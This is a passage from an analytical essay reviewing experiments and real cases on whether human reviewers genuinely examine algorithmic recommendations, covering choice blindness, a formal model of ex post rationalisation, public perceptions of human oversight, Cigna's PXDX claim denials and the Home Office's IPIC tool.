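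Wu also falsely told fifteen older language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu left only a record of the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. A model that rejects the false claim may just be rereading what it wrote earlier.

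In all these human experiments, people defended an option that had been swapped for the one they chose. The caseworker knows that the recommendation came from a machine, which might make him more suspicious than someone who thinks she is looking at her own choice. But he may never have formed a view of his own, in which case he has even less chance of noticing that his reasons don't fit. Choice blindness experiments show that people can produce convincing reasons for an outcome they didn't choose, but we can't infer from them how often reviewers do this.

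### Taking a machine's advice

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested the effect of outside advice. In May 2023, participants were asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge if his body would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, they read advice for or against pushing, with or without a supporting argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". All eight versions used ChatGPT's wording. The results cover the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards what the advice was and who it was attributed to.

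| Labelled source | Supporting argument | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Changing the advice moved the answers by 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made no significant difference, whichever label the advice carried. No group answered without advice, so the experiment can't show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would otherwise have said.

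Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument but didn't follow it more often, which suggests that plausibility wasn't why they followed it. Krügel and colleagues then compared plausibility ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, among people who had followed the advice. When the advice included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it 4.31, against 3.79 among those who thought it came from a moral advisor. Without an argument, the ratings were 3.49 and 3.13. Yet the same people gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that people rationalised their decision afterwards. On their account, people take whatever advice is available to escape an unpleasant dilemma, and then need to justify having taken it. Those who couldn't justify it by ChatGPT's authority told themselves that the advice made sense.

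They reject the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT's advice because they found it more plausible, on the grounds that random assignment would have had to fail. This seems too quick, because the label itself might affect how plausible people find the advice, for instance if they expect little of a chatbot and are pleasantly surprised.

Selection could also explain the difference in ratings. Suppose people follow advice only when the adviser's authority and the plausibility of the advice are together high enough. Those who follow a low-authority adviser will then tend to be the ones who found its advice especially plausible, so they will give higher ratings without having rationalised anything. If so, the gap should be larger among followers than among all participants, and it is. Across all participants, the ratings for argued advice were 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral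 advisor. Rationalisation would produce the same pattern, but a new experiment could separate the two explanations by asking some participants to rate the advice before they decide.

The finding that arguments don't matter may not generalise either. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas. Two of the groups heard answers that they believed came from an AI system but were actually recordings played by a researcher. The answers deliberately contradicted common moral opinion. People conformed more when the supposed AI added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when it only announced its choice (a large standardised difference of 0.80). The groups had only about 40 people each. Still, arguments might well matter more when advice contradicts a view people already hold than when they are looking for a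 way out of a dilemma.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

Trolley problems are far from professional work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Half the teachers believed the 5 came from a colleague, and half believed it came from an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

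A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers were about 1.4 points from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 points from it when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, this distance was 22% larger under the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

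The effect was about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, so the label did little to displace the teachers' judgement. But they were experts, and the answer was almost in front of them. Like the position of the stockings, the label influenced a judgement to which it was irrelevant. Goulas and colleagues didn't ask the teachers to justify their marks. If they had, most teachers would probably have talked about the student's work.

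To explain why only harsh marks benefit from the AI label, Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness in a machine as competence. In the paper's statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47% (the two overlap). This evidence is weak because the teachers rated the grader after giving their own marks, so someone who had left a harsh mark standing might have credited the AI with competence to justify it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive for a similar reason. They also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

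If the asymmetry holds elsewhere, it harms claimants, because a wrongful refusal is a harsh error and the Greek teachers were worse at correcting harsh errors when they believed a machine had made them.

### A formal model of rationalising the past

A reviewer may also want to defend his past decisions. Once he has signed several refusals on the same ground, paying the next similar claim amounts to admitting that those refusals were wrong. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) model this motive in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*. Their main example is a man who pays $100 for a basketball ticket and then drives 60 miles to the game through a snowstorm, although he would have stayed home had the ticket been free. Going lets him tell himself that he loves basketball enough for the purchase to have been sensible.

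In the model, a person makes a choice, learns something new, and then chooses again. At the second choice, the person picks both an action and a way of looking at things, so as to maximise

total utility = (1 − γ) × u(a₁, a₂, s) + γ × [v(a₁, a₂, s) − max v(â₁, â₂, s)]

- a₁ is the first action, which the person can no longer change.
- s is the state of the world, which the person learns after the first action.
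- a₂ is the second action.
- u is material utility, meaning how good the outcome is by the person's real standards.
- v is the rationale, a set of standards that the person may adopt to justify what they did. It must come from a limited set 𝒱 of standards that they could plausibly hold, and u is one of them.
- max v(â₁, â₂, s) is the best score that any available pair of actions could have achieved under that rationale, given what the person now knows.
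- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of the wish to look right in hindsight.

The part in square brackets is rationalisation utility. It is zero when the person's whole course of action looks ideal under the chosen rationale, and negative otherwise. A person with γ = 0 ignores the past and does what is best now.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the caseworker refused four claims last month over missing payslips, when he could have paid them all. He then learns from new guidance that such gaps are nearly always innocent. A fifth claim arrives with the same gap. He could take the lenient view, which is his real standard and on which each of these refusals is worth −1, or the strict view, on which each is worth +1. A payment is worth 0 on either view.

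If he pays the fifth claim, his material utility is −4 because of the four earlier mistakes. His best available excuse is the strict view, on which he scores 4 and five refusals would have scored 5, so his rationalisation utility is −1. If he refuses the claim, his material utility falls to −5, but his rationalisation utility rises to 0 because all five decisions are right on the strict view.

| Decision on the fifth claim | Total utility | With γ = 0.2 | With γ = 0.6 |
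|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −4(1 − γ) − γ | −3.4 | −2.2 |
| Refuse | −5(1 − γ) | −4.0 | −2.0 |

The caseworker pays when γ is below one half and refuses when it is above. A colleague with no earlier refusals to defend would pay at any γ below 1. In the model, the caseworker's standards change when he refuses, so he may sincerely write that missing payslips are a serious matter.

The result depends heavily on which rationales he can adopt. If he could also persuade himself that payslips don't matter, every decision would look equally good in hindsight and he would pay the claim. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend allowing only rationales that some real people would act on if they knew all the facts.

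Some evidence supports the model's prediction that personal responsibility matters. The studies cited for it include a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen, in which people let past costs sway a follow-up investment much more when they had made the initial investment themselves. They also include work by Guenzel on company takeovers, which found that firms become less willing to sell an acquisition that turned out unexpectedly expensive, but that this reluctance is much weaker once the chief executive who bought it has left. Other studies find no effect of past costs at all, and none of this research concerns officials reviewing an algorithm's recommendations. The model also can't explain the caseworker's first refusal, because he had no past mistake to justify at that point.

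Eyster and colleagues also interpret the same formula as a model of organisations. In this version, u is the standard by which an employer would normally judge an employee, 𝒱 contains the other standards the employer would accept, and γ measures how far the employee can influence which one applies. The caseworker doesn't need to deceive himself. He only has to persuade his manager that payslip gaps are serious, and refusing the fifth claim helps him do that. Because the mathematics is the same in both interpretations, an observer can't tell from his decisions alone whether he believes his reasons.

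### Deadlines, managers and compulsory boxes

There is only weak evidence that time pressure leads people to give reasons that did not drive their decision. In the experiment with faces, people who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those with a fixed time. But there was no significant difference between two seconds and five, and even people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces caught no more than 27%. Goulas and colleagues didn't test time pressure or fatigue, but point out that these could make people rely more on a machine or, conceivably, judge more independently. Delay may also matter. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was in front of them and fall back on general ideas about causes. Researchers could test this with caseworkers who write up a whole week's refusals on Friday afternoon.

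Accountability gives people a motive to say things they don't believe. Venerina and colleagues put each participant in one group on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer aloud, four of them before the participant spoke. In that group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with under 3% among participants who heard a supposed AI. If this carries over to offices, a reviewer who writes reasons he doesn't hold is probably trying to satisfy his manager or an appeal body rather than the software.

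People are likely to give a reason when a form requires one. Participants in the experiment with faces were no more likely to lack an explanation after a swap than after a real choice. Wu's web page rejected justifications that were too short or repetitive, but workers still met the requirement with generic praise on more than a third of the swapped trials. Wu notes that having to write something might make people look more closely, or might push them to produce an answer regardless. The experiment had no group that didn't have to write, so it could not test either effect. The reasons a form allows probably matter too. If the benefits office's form lists only grounds found in the eligibility rules, a caseworker who refused because of the score cannot record the real reason by ticking a box.

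## Does a human reviewer make people accept an algorithm's decision?

The caseworker's name at the bottom of the letter may make the claimant more willing to accept the refusal, even though the model effectively made the decision. Researchers have tested for this effect by describing decisions to members of the public and varying what they said about the human. Their experiments measure perceived legitimacy, or something close to it, such as perceived fairness, not normative legitimacy. Most find that people like having a human involved, but the human's job varies between experiments and rarely resembles the caseworker's.

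### An overseer with no stated duties

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), asked 294 Americans each to rate 30 short descriptions of government decisions made by a computer program. The program chose which potholes to fix, which neighbourhoods to patrol, which schools to fund, which health services a patient would receive or which prisoners to parole. Each description gave the share of decisions that were wrong, from 10% to 50%, and said whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program made it, or done neither. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider scored from −100 to +100.

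Compared with notice alone, an overseer raised perceived legitimacy by 11.08 points, and having neither lowered it by 23.02. The difference between an overseer and no governance was therefore 34.1 points. Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered legitimacy by 10.80 points. On these estimates, people would find a program that is wrong 40% of the time, with an overseer, about as legitimate as one that is wrong 10% of the time without any governance.

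Comparing an overseer with no governance probably exaggerates what the overseer adds. Participants in the no-governance condition read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision", which sounds like an admission of neglect and is rarely how real agencies put it. Compared with notice alone, an overseer offsets only about one 10-percentage-point rise in the error rate. An overseer also makes up for less extra error in a system that starts out fairly accurate, because average ratings fell by 17.8 points when the error rate rose from 10% to 20%, but by only 6.0 when it rose from 40% to 50%.

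The description doesn't explain what the overseer does. In the example that Waldman and Martin print, participants learn only that the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision". (Their list of wordings has "a privacy professional", whose expertise seems a poor fit for checking parole decisions.) Participants could not know whether the overseer read any cases, understood the program or had the power to change a result. Some may have assumed that this person would catch many of the errors they had just read about. If so, their higher ratings partly reflect a belief about accuracy.

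Waldman and Martin found that an overseer generally helped more with more important decisions, contrary to what they had expected. Compared with notice, the overseer added a statistically insignificant 2.3 points for potholes, 8.7 for school funding, 12.7 for health services, 16.8 for policing and 19.0 for parole. The unexplained overseer therefore added the most points in decisions where an overseer who merely rubber-stamped the algorithm could do serious harm.

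They also found that algorithmic decisions with an overseer had an average rating of 8.94, while decisions made entirely by people averaged −8.72. These averages are weak grounds for comparison because a separate group of 305 people rated the human decisions, and some of the descriptions said that officials relied on data about people's online browsing. Using that data lowered ratings by 22.76 points for human decision-makers but only 8.33 for programs.

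### Is the human there to catch mistakes?

If people value a human reviewer for correcting errors, they should value one more when the system makes more errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each person made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems, picking the one they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, the option of a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit.

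Job seekers were 27.2 percentage points more likely to choose a system when a human made the decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made them 28.5 points more likely to choose it. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether each feature became more valuable as errors rose. They used equivalence tests because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real change, so a non-significant result on an ordinary test is weak evidence that nothing changed. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction, between the lowest and highest error rates, would be too small to matter. A feature passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its change lay inside that margin.

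| Feature | Average effect on choice | Did its value stay steady as errors rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes the decision | 0.272 | Not shown: fails at ±0.05, passes only at ±0.07 |
| Appeal to a human | 0.156 | Yes, even at ±0.03 |
| Human evaluation from the start | 0.129 | Yes, even at ±0.03 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | Yes, at ±0.05 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | Yes, at ±0.05 |

The human's advantage over an AI deciding alone was 0.285 and 0.289 at the two lower error rates, but fell to 0.239 when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants. The estimated change across the range, −0.046, is inside the margin, but its confidence interval extends outside it, so human involvement failed the test. The drop goes against the error-correction theory, which predicts a rise, but it is no longer significant under a different standard statistical model. Job seekers therefore do not seem to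 have wanted a human more when the system made more mistakes, and it is unclear whether they wanted one less.

People may want a human decision as a mark of respect. They may also doubt that a human would catch the errors, or have assumed that the stated error rate covered the whole process, including the human reviewer. On that assumption, a reviewer would not bring wrongful rejections below the stated rate, yet people still wanted one. Even then, they may have hoped for help that the error rate doesn't measure, such as a reviewer who would consider an unusual career.

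Having the AI make suggestions and a human decide raised the probability that job seekers chose a system by 0.287. Having the AI screen applicants first and a human choose among those who passed raised it by 0.257. Job seekers valued the second arrangement almost as much, even though applicants rejected by the AI never reach the human. This may suggest that people respond more to a human's presence than to what the human can do for them. However, participants saw only the words "AI screens applicants first, human decides", and someone clicking through eight comparisons may not have worked out what that meant for rejected candidates.

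In both kinds of system, the human makes a real decision. Wang and colleagues did not test a reviewer who merely signs, and they warn that a nominal human in the loop gives applicants nothing they can invoke. People may also choose a system without thinking it legitimate. About 8% of the job seekers doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to apply to employers who use it. Someone who needs income support has even less freedom to go elsewhere, so her compliance would be poor evidence that she accepts how the office treats her.

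### A reviewer who usually doesn't look

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) come closest to testing the caseworker's effect in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*. They divided 1,598 Americans into four groups and asked them to rate the fairness of a procedure from 1 to 7 in three settings: police deciding where to carry out body searches, a school board admitting pupils, and an immigration officer assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work.

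One group read about a human who decided without any algorithm, and another about an algorithm that no human could override. The other two groups read about a human who used an algorithm and had the final say. In the high-involvement group, the human also did a full analysis of every case. In the low-involvement group, participants read that the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone" and that the human would only sometimes do their own analysis.

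| Procedure | All settings | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with high human involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

People rated the procedure 0.56 higher overall when a human always examined the case than when the algorithm decided alone. They rated it 0.20 higher when the human usually didn't examine the case. This smaller gain is only just statistically significant when all three settings are combined (p = 0.031), and it isn't significant for police searches or refugee placement separately.

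That is the best evidence against the idea that any human reviewer is enough to make people accept a decision. A reviewer with little involvement may still have a smaller effect, because the low-involvement reviewer scored slightly better than no reviewer. But this reviewer had full discretion and sometimes studied the case. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would presumably score lower, and might do no better than the algorithm alone.

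Hermstrüwer and Langenbach reach a conclusion more comfortable for governments, inferring that people will tolerate a fair amount of delegation. They say people see low involvement and purely human decisions as equally fair, because the difference between 4.84 and 4.89 was not significant (p = 0.168). But they did not run an equivalence test, so "equally" is too strong. In school admissions, the human board was rated significantly fairer, at 5.15 against 4.86.

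In the police column, an officer deciding alone scored 4.51, almost the same as the algorithm alone at 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that participants had lost trust in the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd. If so, an office can't count on a human signature to reassure people who distrust its staff, and many benefit claimants may well distrust them.

### When human oversight makes no difference

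Some studies have found no benefit from human oversight. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional loan process with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations made people think better of the information they had received, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight did either. Exploratory analyses suggested that oversight might make the process look less consistent and more biased. This seems a reasonable worry for borrowers, since a reviewer with the power to make exceptions could use it unfairly.

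*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), by a different team with the same lead author, reported a more favourable result. In the study, 223 people read about a city trying to detect illegal holiday rentals with either a fully automated system or a human and an AI together. They rated the combination as more able and more benevolent, and further analysis suggested that they also credited it with more integrity. The human seemed to improve perceived fairness mainly because people saw more ability and integrity in the combination. If so, the benefit depends on people believing that the human is competent and principled, and it could disappear if the reviewer turns out to be neither.

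The results may conflict because people care whether the human decides or only supervises, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. In the loan study, the human stepped in only when the AI had low confidence in its output, and an earlier study that found no benefit also described a supervisor. But Waldman and Martin's overseer appeared only to supervise and still produced a clear benefit.

The effect of a human reviewer may also depend on whether people can compare procedures. Waldman and Martin showed each person many descriptions with different kinds of governance, and Wang and colleagues put two systems side by side, so the human stood out in both experiments. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach showed each person only one kind of procedure and found fairly small effects. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagtegaal in which people preferred combined human-and-AI decisions on complex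 tasks when they compared the options directly, but not when each person saw only one. A claimant gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the large effects in experiments that invited comparison may overstate how much a caseworker's name would sway her.

### Does it matter whether anyone can follow the reasoning?

None of these experiments asked participants to judge a reviewer's actual reasons. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) came somewhat closer, although it compared human judges with AI judges and did not test a human who uses an algorithm. In the larger of its two experiments, about 5,000 Americans read about a man who was denied bail. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

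Participants rated an AI judge's fairness 0.578 lower than a human judge's on average. A hearing raised the rating by 0.287, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.295. Together these almost exactly cancel the AI judge's disadvantage, and participants rated a human judge with neither as no fairer than an AI judge with both.

So people don't automatically prefer a human decision-maker, but they will forgive a lot of opacity in one. Averaged over cases with and without a hearing, the paper's fitted model predicts a score of about 4.60 for an opaque human and about 4.32 for a transparent algorithm. Transparency alone did not raise the algorithm's score to that of an opaque human.

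Even the opaque judge is presented more favourably than the caseworker. Participants read that the judge was very experienced, highly accurate and "rigorous" before they read that it was impossible to describe in simple terms how the decision came about. Chen and colleagues also distinguish interpretability, meaning that people can see how much each factor mattered, from giving a reason. Under their definition, the sentence about the payslips would not make the refusal interpretable, however clear it is.

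They also tried to find out why people preferred human judges. The belief that humans are more accurate accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap, and the belief that they consider the relevant facts more thoroughly accounted for 27%. A sense that the judge understood the man's perspective explained 12%, and a sense that the man had a chance to put his case explained 2%. These estimates rely on strong assumptions that the experiment couldn't check. If they are even roughly right, much of the credit people give a human is for work they assume the human has done, and the caseworker gets that credit without doing the work.

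People may also find a judgement easier to understand just because a human made it. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023), participants saw identical assessments of whether loan applicants would repay, attributed either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. They considered the model's assessments less fair and less interpretable. In a further comparison, they rated a human who was biased against women about the same as an unbiased model. Mok and colleagues did not study reviewers, but an office that puts a caseworker's name on a model's recommendation changes its apparent source in much the same way.

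### Would any reasons do?

A rationalisation that reads exactly like a real reason will be just as persuasive. Suppose the caseworker and his colleague send identical letters about missing payslips. He wrote his to fit the score, while she would have paid the claim if the payslips had been there. The claimant can't react differently to the two letters, because they say the same thing. Such rationalisations are probably common, since raters in the experiment with swapped photographs could not tell real reasons from invented ones. The broader claim, that a human makes a decision look legitimate whatever the quality of the reasons, would need experimental evidence.

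In the experiments, people often viewed a decision more favorably when a human was involved, even if they knew nothing about that person's reasons. The overseer in Waldman and Martin's study gave no reasons, and neither did the human who chose among applicants in the hiring experiment. Job seekers in that experiment gave a human decision about twice as much weight as a "meaningful explanation". This supports the suspicion that a reviewer's presence alone can make a decision seem more legitimate, though the loan study suggests that it doesn't always do so.

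There is little evidence on how people react when they can see that a reviewer's reasons are bad. None of these studies compared reactions to good and bad reasons from the same reviewer, and no experiment seems to have told people outright that the reviewer was a formality. The closest case is the low-involvement reviewer, and people rated that procedure lower, as they did the opaque judge. Both results suggest that a human's presence would do much less to make people accept a decision if they knew how little the human had contributed, but it could still help.

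The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have just lost something. Most participants judged imaginary decisions about other people, or chose a system before knowing how it would treat them. A real claimant has to decide whether to appeal. If the reviewer gives her a specific but false reason, she might give up because the refusal looks considered, or appeal because she has the two payslips and thinks they will settle it.

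## How often do reviewers in real institutions examine what they approve?

An experimenter can tell participants that a reviewer usually doesn't look at the case, but in a real institution outsiders seldom know how often reviewers look, and managers may not know either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to an article on the legal directory Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that employers did not realise this. Thirty employers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole economy.

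Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. But research on how people interact with algorithms can't show how often staff in a particular office open the file. We need the office's own records for that, and most of what we have in the cases below came from leaks, audits, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

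### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PXDX to check claims against a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis. If a test or treatment isn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, using internal records and interviews with former staff, reported that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

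Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records. One former doctor said they would "click and submit", and that 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the PXDX system, said its claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna disputes this in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit patients have brought against the company in federal court in California. Cigna says its doctors could approve a denial if they agreed with it after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

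An internal Cigna scorecard credited one medical director with 121,000 PXDX claims in the first two months of 2022, which former Cigna doctors said were denials. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had only about 9.5 seconds per claim. In that time, a doctor who knew the policy by heart could compare it with a diagnosis code but could hardly read a patient's history.

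The denials also saved money only if the review was cheap. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than that. Muney defends the system as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to deny, and says he built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it uses such a system.

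Unlike the model in the benefits office, PXDX is easy to understand. A medical director could know exactly why it had flagged a claim, and could write, "Your diagnosis is not on our list for this test." Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, instead got a letter bearing a medical director's signature. It said that his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", and he took this for a clinical judgement by someone who knew nothing about him.

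When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna may have required a history of deficiency from the start, in which case the second letter gave the reason for the first denial late. Or the second doctor may have found a new reason in the file, as the caseworker did with the payslips. The letters don't show which. Cigna says that its PXDX letters give specific reasons and name the coverage policy.

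ProPublica's figures don't include how often a medical director declined to sign. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PXDX to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge has let part of the case go ahead. At that stage he was deciding only whether the claims were plausible, not what the doctors did.

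### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement. It applies rules to data such as nationality, travel documents, health markers and criminal record, and uses no machine learning. Most of what outsiders know about the reviewers comes from training materials that campaigners obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint from a London non-profit, describes the materials in detail.

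The two sides disagree even about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office once told inspectors that the tool's interventions included "detention on reporting", in which officials detain someone who comes to a reporting centre as their bail requires. In the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should progress next and does not recommend whether to grant bail. If that is all IPIC does, other officials may still examine the case after a caseworker accepts the recommendation.

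The caseworker's screen has tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The training materials also tell caseworkers to check the main Home Office databases before deciding cases that may end in removal from the country. Privacy International found no guidance on how to review some other kinds of case.

Caseworkers who reject a recommendation must pick a reason from a drop-down menu and may add an explanation in a text box, but those who accept one give no reason. In several versions of the tool, they have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes caseworkers with heavy backlogs towards accepting recommendations.

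Requiring a reason only for rejections probably does push caseworkers a little towards accepting, but the difference in effort may be smaller than it looks. Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other systems so that IPIC doesn't recommend the person again, but the Home Office says accepting one takes work too, because nothing happens until staff enter the action in the main casework systems. The menu also has an innocent purpose, according to the training materials, which is to help find faults in the rules and the data. If the Home Office made staff justify acceptances, it might get little more than the generic praise that Wu's online workers typed to get past a compulsory box.

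Lawyers for migrants told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without recording any reason. A blank record can't mislead anyone the way the sentence about payslips does, but it matters more to the migrant because a lawyer can't tell whether the caseworker checked every tab or none.

The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation behind a decision affecting an irregular migrant, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO accepted its account of the tool, but the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, and the evidence it cited on human review was the user guides and the Home Office's own explanations. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, which could reveal a bad rule but not necessarily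 a caseworker who accepts everything. Managers can generate reports on all activity in IPIC, so the Home Office could presumably calculate an acceptance rate. Privacy International's case is based on how the screens work, and an acceptance rate would make it much stronger.

Privacy International's complaint also covers a tool for people the Home Office tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. Officials review each person's tracking every three months. The tool calculated a harm score and recommended whether the person should keep an ankle tag or move to a handheld device on which they must scan their fingerprints several times a day. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it says it used the tool in every case.

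The Home Office says it dropped the tool that August because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Staff may still have been examining cases themselves, since approving recommendations without checking them should have saved time. But officials had to gather information and fill in a form before they got a recommendation, which could have used up any time saved. In May 2024, a Home Office letter about one person's tracking mentioned a recommendation from an automated tool. Privacy International says this contradicts the Home Office's claim that it had dropped the tool, although the recommendation might have been an old one.

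### Wagner's criteria

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the results. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising it, five of which can be compared with what is known about Cigna and IPIC.

| What the reviewer needs | Cigna's medical directors | Home Office caseworkers using IPIC |
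|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 1.2 seconds per claim on average, which Cigna disputes | No figure |
| Qualifications for the task | They are doctors | Training guides, some with no advice on how to review a case |
| A system that fits the person, rather than the reverse | They sign in batches, and a monthly scorecard tracks their speed | Some versions set the order of cases, and all supply a menu of reasons for rejecting |
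| All the relevant information | No patient file, according to former staff | Details on screen, and other databases to consult |
| Authority to disagree, and regular use of it | They sign if they agree, according to Cigna; no figure for refusals | They can reject; no figure for rejections |

Wagner's other two criteria are heavy personal liability and a lack of support. Heavy liability may mean the person is there mainly to take the blame. Support matters most in jobs such as social media moderation, where people look at disturbing images all day. Wagner describes low-paid Facebook moderators who had a few seconds for each item. One algorithm chose what they saw, and another checked their decisions for consistency.

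The criteria are useful because they separate problems that a single label would hide. Cigna's medical directors were well qualified, but according to former employees, they had neither the time nor the records to use their training. The Home Office caseworkers had much more information but may not have looked at it. None of the criteria covers whether the reviewer's stated reasons influenced the outcome. A caseworker with an hour per file and every relevant document could still decide from the score and then look for something to cite.

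The criterion about disagreement is the most problematic. Wagner considers it "highly likely" that reviewers have too little agency if they only very rarely disagree with the machine, but whether this is so depends on how often the machine is wrong. If 998 of every 1,000 recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer will disagree with only two of them.

One of Wagner's examples shows another reason why staff might always follow an algorithm's recommendations. Border police in some places use software that estimates from passenger records and social media which travellers are likely to be criminals. People familiar with the practice told Wagner that an officer was highly unlikely to ignore a lead from the software, partly because the police use each search to test whether it is targeting the right people. Searching only the travellers whom officers found suspicious would spoil the test. So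 officers may be following every recommendation on purpose, even though innocent travellers still get searched.

Wagner also cites the EU border agency's figure that a guard doing ordinary border checks has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner infers that guards would not have much longer to review an automated recommendation, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have timed such reviews.

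### What an approval rate can tell us

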